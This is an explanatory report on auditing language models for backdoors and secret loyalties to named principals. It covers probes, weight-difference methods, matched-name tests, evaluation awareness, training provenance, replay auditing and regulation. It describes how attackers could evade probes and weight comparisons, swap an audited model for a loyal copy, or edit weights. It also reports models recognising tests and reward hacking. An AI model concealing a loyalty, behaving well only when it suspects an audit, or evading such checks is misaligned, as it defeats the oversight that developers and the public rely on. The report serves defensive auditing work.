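A probe is a simple formula that reads a property from a model's internal activity. The auditor collects two sets of texts that differ in one respect, such as admissions and denials of bad intent, and records the activity each set produces. For a new prompt, one simple probe computes:

score = (average activity for set 1 − average activity for set 2) · activity for the new prompt

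The dot means the probe multiplies corresponding numbers and adds the results. A high score indicates the new activity resembles the first set.

In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues applied probes to Anthropic's sleeper agents, which wrote insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports an AUROC above 99%, even when the texts used to fit the probe contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen triggered prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so guessing gives 50%.

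The probe doesn't tell an auditor what the trigger is. It responds when the trigger is present, so it is more useful for monitoring a model in use than for examining it beforehand. Even in monitoring, it has the same problem as screening data for rare poison. With a 1% false-alarm rate, a trigger that occurred once in a million requests would produce about 10,000 false alarms for each correct one. An attacker who knew about the probe might also train the model to evade it.

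*LLM Forensics* (2026) suggests that recognising a trigger and acting on it involve different parts of a model. The researchers planted triggers that made models with 1 and 8 billion parameters switch from English to French or German. Sparse autoencoder features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but disabling those features did not always stop the switch. Other features controlled the switch, and some could cause it without the trigger. The researchers knew the triggers in advance, so they could compare prompts with and without them.

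Haselhorst and colleagues designed a method for auditors who don't know the trigger. It needs the suspect model, a public model presumed clean, and about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The auditor trains the clean model to reproduce the suspect model's internal activity on those prompts, then runs both models on a larger set. The clean model has learned the suspect model's ordinary behaviour but has never encountered the trigger, so the two should differ most on prompts close to it. The method ranks the prompts by how much the models differ, and the auditor tries to guess the trigger from the ranking.

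The ranking of prompts was measured with nDCG, which equals 1 when the most relevant prompts come first. For a model backdoored with poisoned preference data, the ranking scored 0.91, compared with 0.31 for a random order. For a copy of a sleeper agent, it scored only 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order. The closest case to a political loyalty was a model that favoured redistribution when a user claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position. The ranking for that model scored 0.63, or 0.32 counting only the ten highest-ranked groups of prompts.

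The method relies on the collection containing prompts close to the trigger. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the 518 groups of test prompts without knowing that any backdoor existed, but the researchers specified a few groups close to the triggers because they expected any large collection to contain them. That expectation is plausible for a model triggered by enthusiasm for Harry Potter, but less so for one triggered by a private password.

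### Comparing a model with its earlier version

An auditor who has the model from before fine-tuning can investigate what the fine-tuning changed. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) compared several ways of doing this on Qwen3.5-4B. They planted five backdoors, one of which made the model express a negative view of Elon Musk whenever a prompt was about him.

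The most successful method compares weights. It subtracts the old weights from the new:

ΔW = W(suspect) − W(earlier version)

It then finds the strongest directions in the difference, estimates which words each direction makes more likely in the model's output, and ranks them. If a backdoor makes the model talk about whales, "whale" should rank near the top for one of the directions. The method doesn't require the trigger or the poisoned data. In 11 of 12 settings, it ranked a word that identified the backdoor among its first ten.

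That figure measures where a known word appeared, but a real auditor wouldn't know the word in advance. The method produces 16 lists for every layer of the model, and the auditor has to recognise which ones are meaningful. This is easier for "whale" than for a tendency to favour one government in procurement advice.

Other methods compare the two models' internal activity or output probabilities on ordinary text. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that these methods fail if the attacker trains the model to match the earlier version on prompts without the trigger. This training barely affects the weight comparison. An attacker can hide a backdoor from the weight comparison in other ways, but the activity and output methods still detect it. Since no method resisted both kinds of evasion, an auditor should use at least two.

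For each backdoor, the team also trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Checking the controls showed that two apparent detections were false. One method, which searches for the trigger instead of the behaviour, ranked the trigger just as high in a harmless control. The method can therefore pick out text that a model has learned to recognise but that doesn't activate anything.

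A developer would have more trouble finding a backdoor by comparing model versions than these results suggest. One of the backdoors came from only 2,400 training examples, half of them poisoned, so it made up much of the difference between versions. Full post-training can involve millions of examples, and a planted loyalty would account for a small part of the difference. Comparing checkpoints at short intervals would help, particularly those from just before and after the developer adds one supplier's data. The comparison may show nothing if the earlier checkpoint already contains the backdoor.

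### Testing for loyalty to a named principal

An auditor who suspects that a model is secretly loyal to a particular principal can run the same scenarios with different names. The design below is a proposal that extends the comparison in Lamerton and Roger's audits.

The auditor chooses several alternatives who resemble the principal in office, fame, politics and news coverage. The auditor then writes scenarios in which the model must make a choice that could help the named person, such as how prominently to mention an allegation in a briefing. The auditor runs every scenario with every name, keeping the rest of the wording identical. Before a judge scores the answers, a program replaces the names with a neutral label, because the judge may itself be biased.

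People differ in ways that no set of alternatives can fully match. A model may treat a politician favourably because news reports did, without anyone having planted a loyalty. The auditor therefore runs the same test on a reference model, such as an earlier checkpoint, and calculates:

unexplained bias = (A − alternatives, in the suspect) − (A − alternatives, in the reference)

Here A is the share of answers that favour the suspected principal, and "alternatives" is the average share for the others.

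Suppose the auditor runs 2,000 scenarios with politician A and four alternatives. The suspect model favours A in 56% of answers and the others in 50%. The standard error of this six-point gap, which measures the effect of chance, is about 1.2 points, so the gap is almost certainly real. But the earlier checkpoint favours A in 53% and the others in 50%. Half of the gap was already there, which leaves an unexplained bias of three points. This figure combines the noise from both models, so its standard error is about 1.8 points, and the bias could easily be due to chance.

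The auditor would need about 5,400 scenarios to have an 80% chance of detecting a true three-point bias. Running each scenario with five names on two models means collecting 54,000 answers. An automated audit could produce this many, though a person could check only a sample.

Small biases quickly become expensive to detect. For a comparison of two names in one model, with rates near 50%, the number of answers per name is approximately:

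n = 3.92 / d²

Here d is the difference as a fraction. The formula allows a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of missing a real difference.

| True difference | Answers needed per name |
|---|---|
| 20 points | 98 |
| 10 points | 392 |
| 5 points | 1,568 |
| 2 points | 9,800 |
| 1 point | 39,200 |

These numbers are valid only if the answers are independent. Asking 20 questions 100 times each gives much less information than asking 2,000 different questions, because one oddly worded scenario can affect 100 answers. If the correlation between answers to the same question were 0.1, those 2,000 answers would give only about as much information as 180 independent ones.

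Testing more principals also makes false alarms more likely. With 25 principals and a 5% threshold, an auditor should expect an average of 1.25 false alarms even if the model is clean. Lowering the threshold to 0.2% for each principal would correct for this but roughly double the number of answers required per test. With 2,000 principals, the corrected threshold would require roughly three times as many answers per test as the 5% threshold, so most of the increase in total answers would come from the number of tests.

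An average over all scenarios can hide a narrow loyalty. Suppose the model always favours A when the activation condition is present, but only one scenario in 100 contains it. If the normal rate is 50%, the overall difference is half a percentage point, and the auditor would need about 157,000 answers per name to detect it. Among the scenarios that contain the condition, the difference is 50 points, and fewer than 20 answers would be enough. Auditors should therefore look for large differences within each type of scenario as well as a small difference overall, and correct further for the number of types.

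Lamerton and Roger found the same dependence on the activation condition when they ran Petri on their 7B model with the real principal and four alternatives. The real principal stood out on three of Petri's four scores when the auditor knew both the principal and the activation condition, but did not differ meaningfully from the alternatives when the auditor knew only the principal.

Some principals have no close match for comparison. A company's chief executive, for example, has a special place in its model's information about itself, as the Grok case showed. The auditor could instead attribute the executive's record and requests to an invented person in the same position. If the model still shows favouritism, it may simply be responding to the record. If the favouritism appears only with the real name, a loyalty is more plausible, although ordinary deference is still possible. The test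 measures unequal treatment and can't establish that anyone intended it.

### Models that recognise a test

A loyal model could pass all these behavioural tests by acting normally whenever it suspected an audit. For Anthropic's system card on Claude Mythos 5.2, investigators used interpretability tools to look for signs that the model recognised a test and that this influenced a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that they found such signs in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. It criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed as a result. Without one, outsiders can't tell how far to discount a good audit result.

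One response is to make tests more realistic. Anthropic rewrote Petri's scenarios and added a classifier that makes the auditor revise implausible messages. Together, these changes reduced the rate at which models recognised a test by a median of 47.3% across Claude models. Anthropic counted only cases in which the model said it was being tested, so silent recognition may have fallen less. However, some models overlooked opportunities for misbehaviour in the revised scenarios, where they came later and were less conspicuous.

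Researchers in the Anthropic Fellows Program gave the auditor system prompts, tools and code from real deployments. Anthropic reports that in audits for reward hacking, the simulated conversations won 32.8% of comparisons for realism, up from 4.6%. The rate of reward hacking did not change significantly. This could mean that recognising the test had little effect on reward hacking, or that the audits were still too unrealistic to reveal an effect.

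Test recognition is less of a problem for white-box comparisons, because a model can't alter its weights when it detects an audit. It also matters less for a backdoor with a password than for a broad loyalty, where the model itself assesses when acting is safe. An auditor could run the matched-principal test in both realistic settings and obviously artificial ones. A preference for A that appeared only in the realistic settings would be much stronger evidence of concealment than a small preference in both.

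Researchers have tested auditing methods almost entirely on models they made themselves. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow fine-tuning may leave clearer traces than goals a model acquires gradually, so real cases could be harder to find. They partly address this by training the same behaviour in several ways, which exposes tools that work on only one kind of model. A tool that works on all of their models could still miss an attack that differs from them.

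### What developers and institutes report

Anthropic has included Petri in its assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. It has since handed development of the tool to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, saying this would make the results seem more neutral. Independence also helps when testing for hidden loyalties, because a model could plausibly be loyal to its developer's own executives. Petri 3.0 has an add-on, Dish, that runs tests with a model's real system prompt and surrounding software.

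In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that its automated audit found slightly more misaligned behaviour than in an earlier Opus model. It also raised its assessment of alignment risk from "very low" to "low". Both are broad judgements about misbehaviour, so a loyalty that rarely activated would hardly affect them.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) addresses sabotage of training more directly. It claims that the risk from "deliberately engineered misalignment" is low. Its stated limitations include forms of misalignment that depend on context and may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects. A narrow secret loyalty would fit that description.

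The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models sabotage AI research. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes software for these tests, built on Petri, that simulates a coding agent working inside an AI company. A model with a hidden loyalty could tamper with its successor while doing this kind of work, so the test might catch a loyalty that was always active. A model that sabotaged research only when its principal stood to gain could pass unless the scenario included that principal.

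It is unclear whether any developer or government institute tests models for loyalty to named principals before release. The new scenarios that Anthropic listed when it released Petri 2.0 cover collusion between models, conflicts between professional duties and ethics, and access to a model without safety limits. None of these scenarios compares how a model treats different people, companies or states.

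## Records and proofs of what went into training

An audit covers only the copy of the model that the auditors received. It can't establish how the developer made that copy, or whether users are getting the same one. To show both, the developer needs a provenance record of who supplied each item, who changed it, and which data and code produced which weights.

An accurate record can still describe poisoned data. If one of Rando and Tramèr's annotators reverses a label, the record will correctly show that this annotator submitted it. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) warns against automatically treating a signed record as proof that a system is safe. Records are useful, though, because an attacker who can't add unrecorded data has to put the poison where filters and reviewers can see it. Once someone discovers a backdoor, the record also shows which other items came from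 the same source and which models learned from them.

### One label and one verifier update

Provenance records depend on hashes. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short code, typically 32 bytes, and changing a single character of the file produces a completely different code. A digital signature ties a hash to whoever holds a secret key. An append-only log accepts new entries but no changes to old ones, usually because each entry includes the hash of the one before.

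The two tables show how a developer could combine these tools. The first follows a preference label from the annotator to the released model.

| Step | What the hash covers | Signature and approval | Log entry | Attack it would expose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An annotator compares two answers | Prompt, answers and label | The annotator's account signs | Annotator, time and task | Someone at the vendor reverses the label later |
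| The vendor delivers a batch | Every label in the batch | The vendor signs and the developer accepts | Vendor and number of items | Someone adds or replaces items on the way |
| The developer filters the data | Data before and after, and the filter's code | An engineer signs and a second person approves | Items removed, with reasons | Someone adds undeclared items or deletes chosen ones |
| The developer trains the model | Dataset, code, starting weights and finished weights | Two people approve the run and the training system signs | Hash of each checkpoint | Someone substitutes another dataset after approval |
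| The developer releases the model | Finished weights and system prompt | Two people approve and the release system signs | Version sent to users | Someone swaps the audited model for another |

The second follows a change to a verifier.

| Step | What the hash covers | Signature and approval | Log entry | Attack it would expose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer submits the change | Old and new code and tests | The engineer signs and names any AI agent that wrote the code | Author, time and reason | Someone edits the verifier anonymously |
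| A colleague reviews it | The exact version reviewed | The colleague approves | Reviewer and decision | Someone alters the code after approval |
| A server builds the program | Code, software libraries and finished program | The server signs | Build settings | Someone slips in a tampered library |
| The verifier scores answers | The program in use | The training system checks for an approval | Verifier version at each step | Someone uses an unapproved verifier for part of the run |
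| The developer releases the model | Finished weights and list of verifier versions | Two people approve and the release system signs | Link between the weights and those versions | Someone conceals which verifier set the rewards |

Neither record would expose an annotator who lies from the start or a reviewer who approves a harmful rule.

The developer can use a Merkle tree to prove that a label is in the dataset without disclosing the other labels. Software builds the tree by hashing every label, then hashing those hashes in pairs until only one is left. For a dataset of 42,537 pairs, like the one Rando and Tramèr used, the proof takes at most 16 hashes, or about half a kilobyte.

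Someone who controlled the whole log could rewrite an old entry and recalculate every later hash. The developer should therefore regularly send the latest hash to an outside party, who could then show that the log had changed.

### Signatures and build records

Signing is the most mature of these techniques, and it works on files of any size. *Sentry* (2025) describes how Sigstore, a signing system for software, applies to datasets and models. Sigstore confirms the signer's identity through an existing login account and records the signature in a log that others can check. NVIDIA signs models in its NGC catalogue.

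Users often run a different file from the one the developer signed, because many download a quantized model, a compressed version that usually comes from a third party. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined the 200 most-downloaded collections of quantized models in the GGUF format on Hugging Face. Of the 198 that contained a usable file, none recorded enough information for an outsider to reproduce that file exactly, partly because the format has no field for the compiler and hardware settings. By comparison, automated tests can reproduce over 96% of the packages in Debian, a version of the Linux operating system.

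Compressed models were hard to reproduce mostly because their publishers kept poor records. For four collections that disclosed their other inputs, Liu and Tsai worked out the missing settings and reproduced seven of eight files bit for bit. Until publishers record these settings, a dishonest publisher can put a backdoor in the compressed model and sign it with their own valid signature.

Ordinary software development also has methods for keeping build records. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) describes in-toto, a system that produces a signed statement for each production step, and SLSA, a standard that uses such statements to record how a program was built. A developer can already use both for a verifier, since it is an ordinary program. They are less suited to training data. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) notes that SLSA and Sigstore largely overlook where data came from and how models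 evolve. It proposes blocking a model's release until the developer's claims about training are verified, but adds that subtle backdoors may need separate tests.

Some companies also publish an AI bill of materials, a list of the models and datasets in a product. The list can help a customer find every product that used a compromised dataset, but it doesn't show who changed the dataset or whether anyone reviewed the change.

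### Checking that a training record is true

A dishonest developer could train on one dataset and sign a record that names another. An outsider can check the record by using special hardware, repeating some of the training, or verifying a mathematical proof.

#### Attested hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer that shields a program from the machine's owner. The hardware signs a hash of the software it loaded, so an outsider can confirm which training program ran. If that program also hashes its data and the finished weights, the signed statement can link the program, data and weights, but it can't show that the data was harmless.

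Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that confidential computing slowed language models on NVIDIA's B200 processors by only 1% to 3% with well-configured software, but by 30% to 40% with standard settings. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports losses of 17.7% for Mistral-7B and 21.1% for Qwen3-30B-A3B on one H100, an older processor. These figures are for models answering requests. Training across many processors may slow down more, because part of the slowdown comes from encrypting the data that processors exchange.

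#### Repeating the training

An auditor can repeat a training step and compare the result with the recorded one. The results often differ slightly even when everyone is honest, because computers round numbers and different processors add them in different orders.

Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, solved this by fixing the order of every calculation in the pretraining of a 1.61-billion-parameter model. They published hashes for its roughly 81,000 steps, and anyone can replay a step on an ordinary computer. Training took about five times as long as usual, or nearly seven times with hashing. A replay would expose training on data that wasn't in the published dataset, but it would still match the hashes if the published dataset itself contained poisoned examples.

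Replaying a random sample of steps is cheaper. If an attacker altered k of N steps and the auditor checks s of them, the chance of picking at least one altered step is:

P = 1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Checking 10 of 200 steps gives a 5% chance of finding the altered step if there is only one, and a 41% chance of finding at least one if there are ten.

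A small attack could easily escape such a check. In a study that Anthropic ran with the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 250 malicious documents in the pretraining data were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. If an attacker secretly added one document to each of 250 steps of Open-1B's training, checking 1% of the steps would have about a 92% chance of exposing it. The attacker could instead put all 250 documents into one step, which would reduce the chance to 1%, although the backdoor might form less reliably.

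Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) tried to choose the steps more efficiently in *ReplayAudit*. Their system is for customers who pay another company to fine-tune a model. The company seals its records before the auditor chooses what to replay, and the auditor concentrates on steps with unusual reported changes. In one test with a 7-billion-parameter model, the auditor caught a false record after 145 seconds, compared with 363 seconds for the training itself.

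Choosing steps this way cut the time for a full audit by 49% and 67% in two tests where someone had changed the learning rate. It increased the time by 38% when someone had skipped updates, because the skipped steps did not look unusual. In these comparisons, Xia and colleagues used their knowledge of the attack to decide how many steps to check, which a real auditor couldn't do. The system is not designed to detect harmful data that the company recorded correctly.

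*Verde* (2025) describes an arrangement in which several companies run the same training. If their results differ, a referee settles the dispute by repeating a small part of the calculation. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, combine occasional replays with quick fingerprints of the model's behaviour. Their method can also show whether training included certain data, so a developer could prove that it had left out a compromised supplier's batch.

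Reinforcement learning would be harder to replay than imitation, because the auditor would also have to reproduce the model's answers and the scores they received.

#### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that somebody carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the private data behind it. Proving every training step this way is far too slow for language models. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo et al., 2026) cites Kaizen, a system that needs 882 seconds per step for an image-recognition network with 10 million parameters. At that rate, proving 2,300 steps, the length of Olmo 3.1's reinforcement learning, would take more than 23 days even for a network this small.

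Liang and colleagues instead prove a finished model's score on a test. The developer commits to a hash-like code for the weights before the auditor chooses the questions. This prevents the developer from reporting one model's score as another's, but it doesn't show how the developer trained the model. A backdoored model would still pass if the questions didn't contain the trigger.

The table gives the largest model and the measured cost for each method.

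| Method | Work | Largest model | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attested hardware | *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* | 30B, answering requests only | 21.1% lower throughput |
| Replay of any step | Donaghy and colleagues | 1.61B | Training about 5 times slower |
| Several runs and a referee | *Verde* | 1B | About 60% extra per run, with at least two runs |
| Replay of sampled steps | Xia and colleagues | 7B for an audit, 14B for replay alone | Training 13% to 50% slower at 7B |
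| Fingerprints and some replay | Liu and Sharma | 2B | Described as minimal |
| Proof of every step | Kaizen | 10 million parameters | 882 seconds per step |
| Proof of a test score | Liang and colleagues | 13B, estimated from tests of separate parts | 131 seconds for 512 tokens |

### Plans A, B and C

In January 2026, Tom Davidson of Forethought described three levels of protection against secret loyalties. Under Plan A, a company tracks all its training data in a tamper-proof way, audits the trained model, and stops anyone from swapping a widely used model for one with different weights or a different prompt. Plan B omits the data tracking, and Plan C includes only the audits. Davidson suspects that the leading companies are at Plan C.

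Under Plan C, an attacker can train a private copy of the model to be loyal, let the auditors examine the honest model, and then replace the honest model with the loyal copy on the company's servers. The attacker doesn't need to poison the company's data. Even a perfect audit would miss this, because the auditors would never see the loyal copy. To prevent it, each server could hash the weights and system prompt it loads and refuse to run anything the auditors had not approved. This check works only if the attacker can't change the list of approved hashes.

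Davidson expects Plan B to be inadequate in the long run, because an attacker who can add untracked data might use any password as a trigger. Under Plan A, the company has a chance to filter out the poison before training and can use the saved data to guide audits afterwards. But someone with access to a partly trained model might create innocent-looking data designed to influence that particular model. Davidson therefore recommends extra caution with data that people or AI systems produce midway through training.

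Davidson thinks companies will more likely than not have adopted Plan A by the time such attacks could be catastrophic, because advanced AI could help build the tracking systems. But if superhuman AI arrives within a few years, companies may only have time for Plan B.

Tracking should cover safety classifiers as well as the main model. Bowers, Ali and colleagues found in *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers* (2026) that these classifiers can be poisoned too.

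### Weights that someone edits after training

Records also need to cover the weights, because the neuron-editing backdoor that Microsoft described in November 2026 does not change the training data. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the technique, called Lazarus, requires no retraining and that the edited agent behaves normally in standard safety tests. Microsoft has not seen attackers use it.

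The attacker needs write access to the stored weights, which they could get through a compromised account or storage system. If the training system recorded a hash of the weights as soon as training finished, checking the weights against that hash would reveal the edit. If the developer hashes and signs the weights only at release, the signature may cover the edited version.

Microsoft recommends comparing each checkpoint with the model it supposedly came from, before deployment and after every update. Ordinary fine-tuning changes weights throughout the model, whereas these edits tend to make large changes in a few places. Reliable detection requires the original weights, and a company that downloads a model from an unofficial source may not have a trustworthy copy of them.

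### Insiders and executives

Records offer little protection if one person can change the data, approve the change and edit the log. Under two-person approval, a change takes effect only after a second authorised person approves that exact version. This requirement should cover datasets, rubrics, verifiers, weights and access rules.

An engineer who can choose who reviews a change needs only one accomplice. If the company picks the reviewer at random from 50 qualified people, that accomplice has a 2% chance of being picked. The engineer could withdraw the change and try again, but this would take 50 attempts on average, all of them logged. If AI agents write and review the changes, the company should use different models for the two jobs, since copies of the same model might share a hidden loyalty.

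Executives need to follow the same rule, because Davidson and colleagues' main concern is a chief executive who uses AI to bypass the staff. A chief executive can also pressure a reviewer. A company could therefore require approval from a security officer whom only the board can dismiss, and send copies of the log to an outside auditor. It could allow emergency changes with a single approval but automatically notify the board of each one. These measures may fail if the chief executive also controls the board. A regulator or outside auditor would then need direct access to the records.

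### Laws, guidance and company commitments

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to take measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning and tampering with pre-trained components. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the date for systems like applicant screening to December 2027 at the latest.

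Separate rules for general-purpose models have been binding since 2 August 2025. Developers must document where their training data came from and how they selected it, with some exceptions for open models. Developers of models that pose systemic risks must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the rules took effect.

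The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, is voluntary, and developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its measures against insider threats include checking training data for signs of tampering. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign.

California's SB 53, a law that has applied since 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework describing how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification by insiders or outsiders. A secret change that the chief executive approved might not count as unauthorised.

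In July 2024, the US standards agency NIST published voluntary guidance on secure AI development, which recommends checking data for poisoning and tampering before using it to train, fine-tune or align a model. In March 2025, NIST published a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, including poisoning, and of possible defences.

In May 2025, the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI issued joint advice on AI data with agencies from the UK, Australia and New Zealand. They recommended hashes, digital signatures and an append-only record of changes to data. The advice is voluntary, as is a January 2025 code in which the UK government asks developers to publish hashes for the model components they share.

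OpenAI said in 2024 that access to its model weights required approval from more than one person, and Anthropic announced a similar rule in May 2025. Anthropic's security standard at the time did not aim to stop sophisticated insiders. Requiring approval for access to weights also doesn't stop someone from poisoning a dataset or rubric that the official training run then uses. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of keeping central records of all its critical AI development and using AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by staff and models. This would bring the company closer to Plan A, but Anthropic grades its own progress on this public goal, and outsiders can't enforce it.
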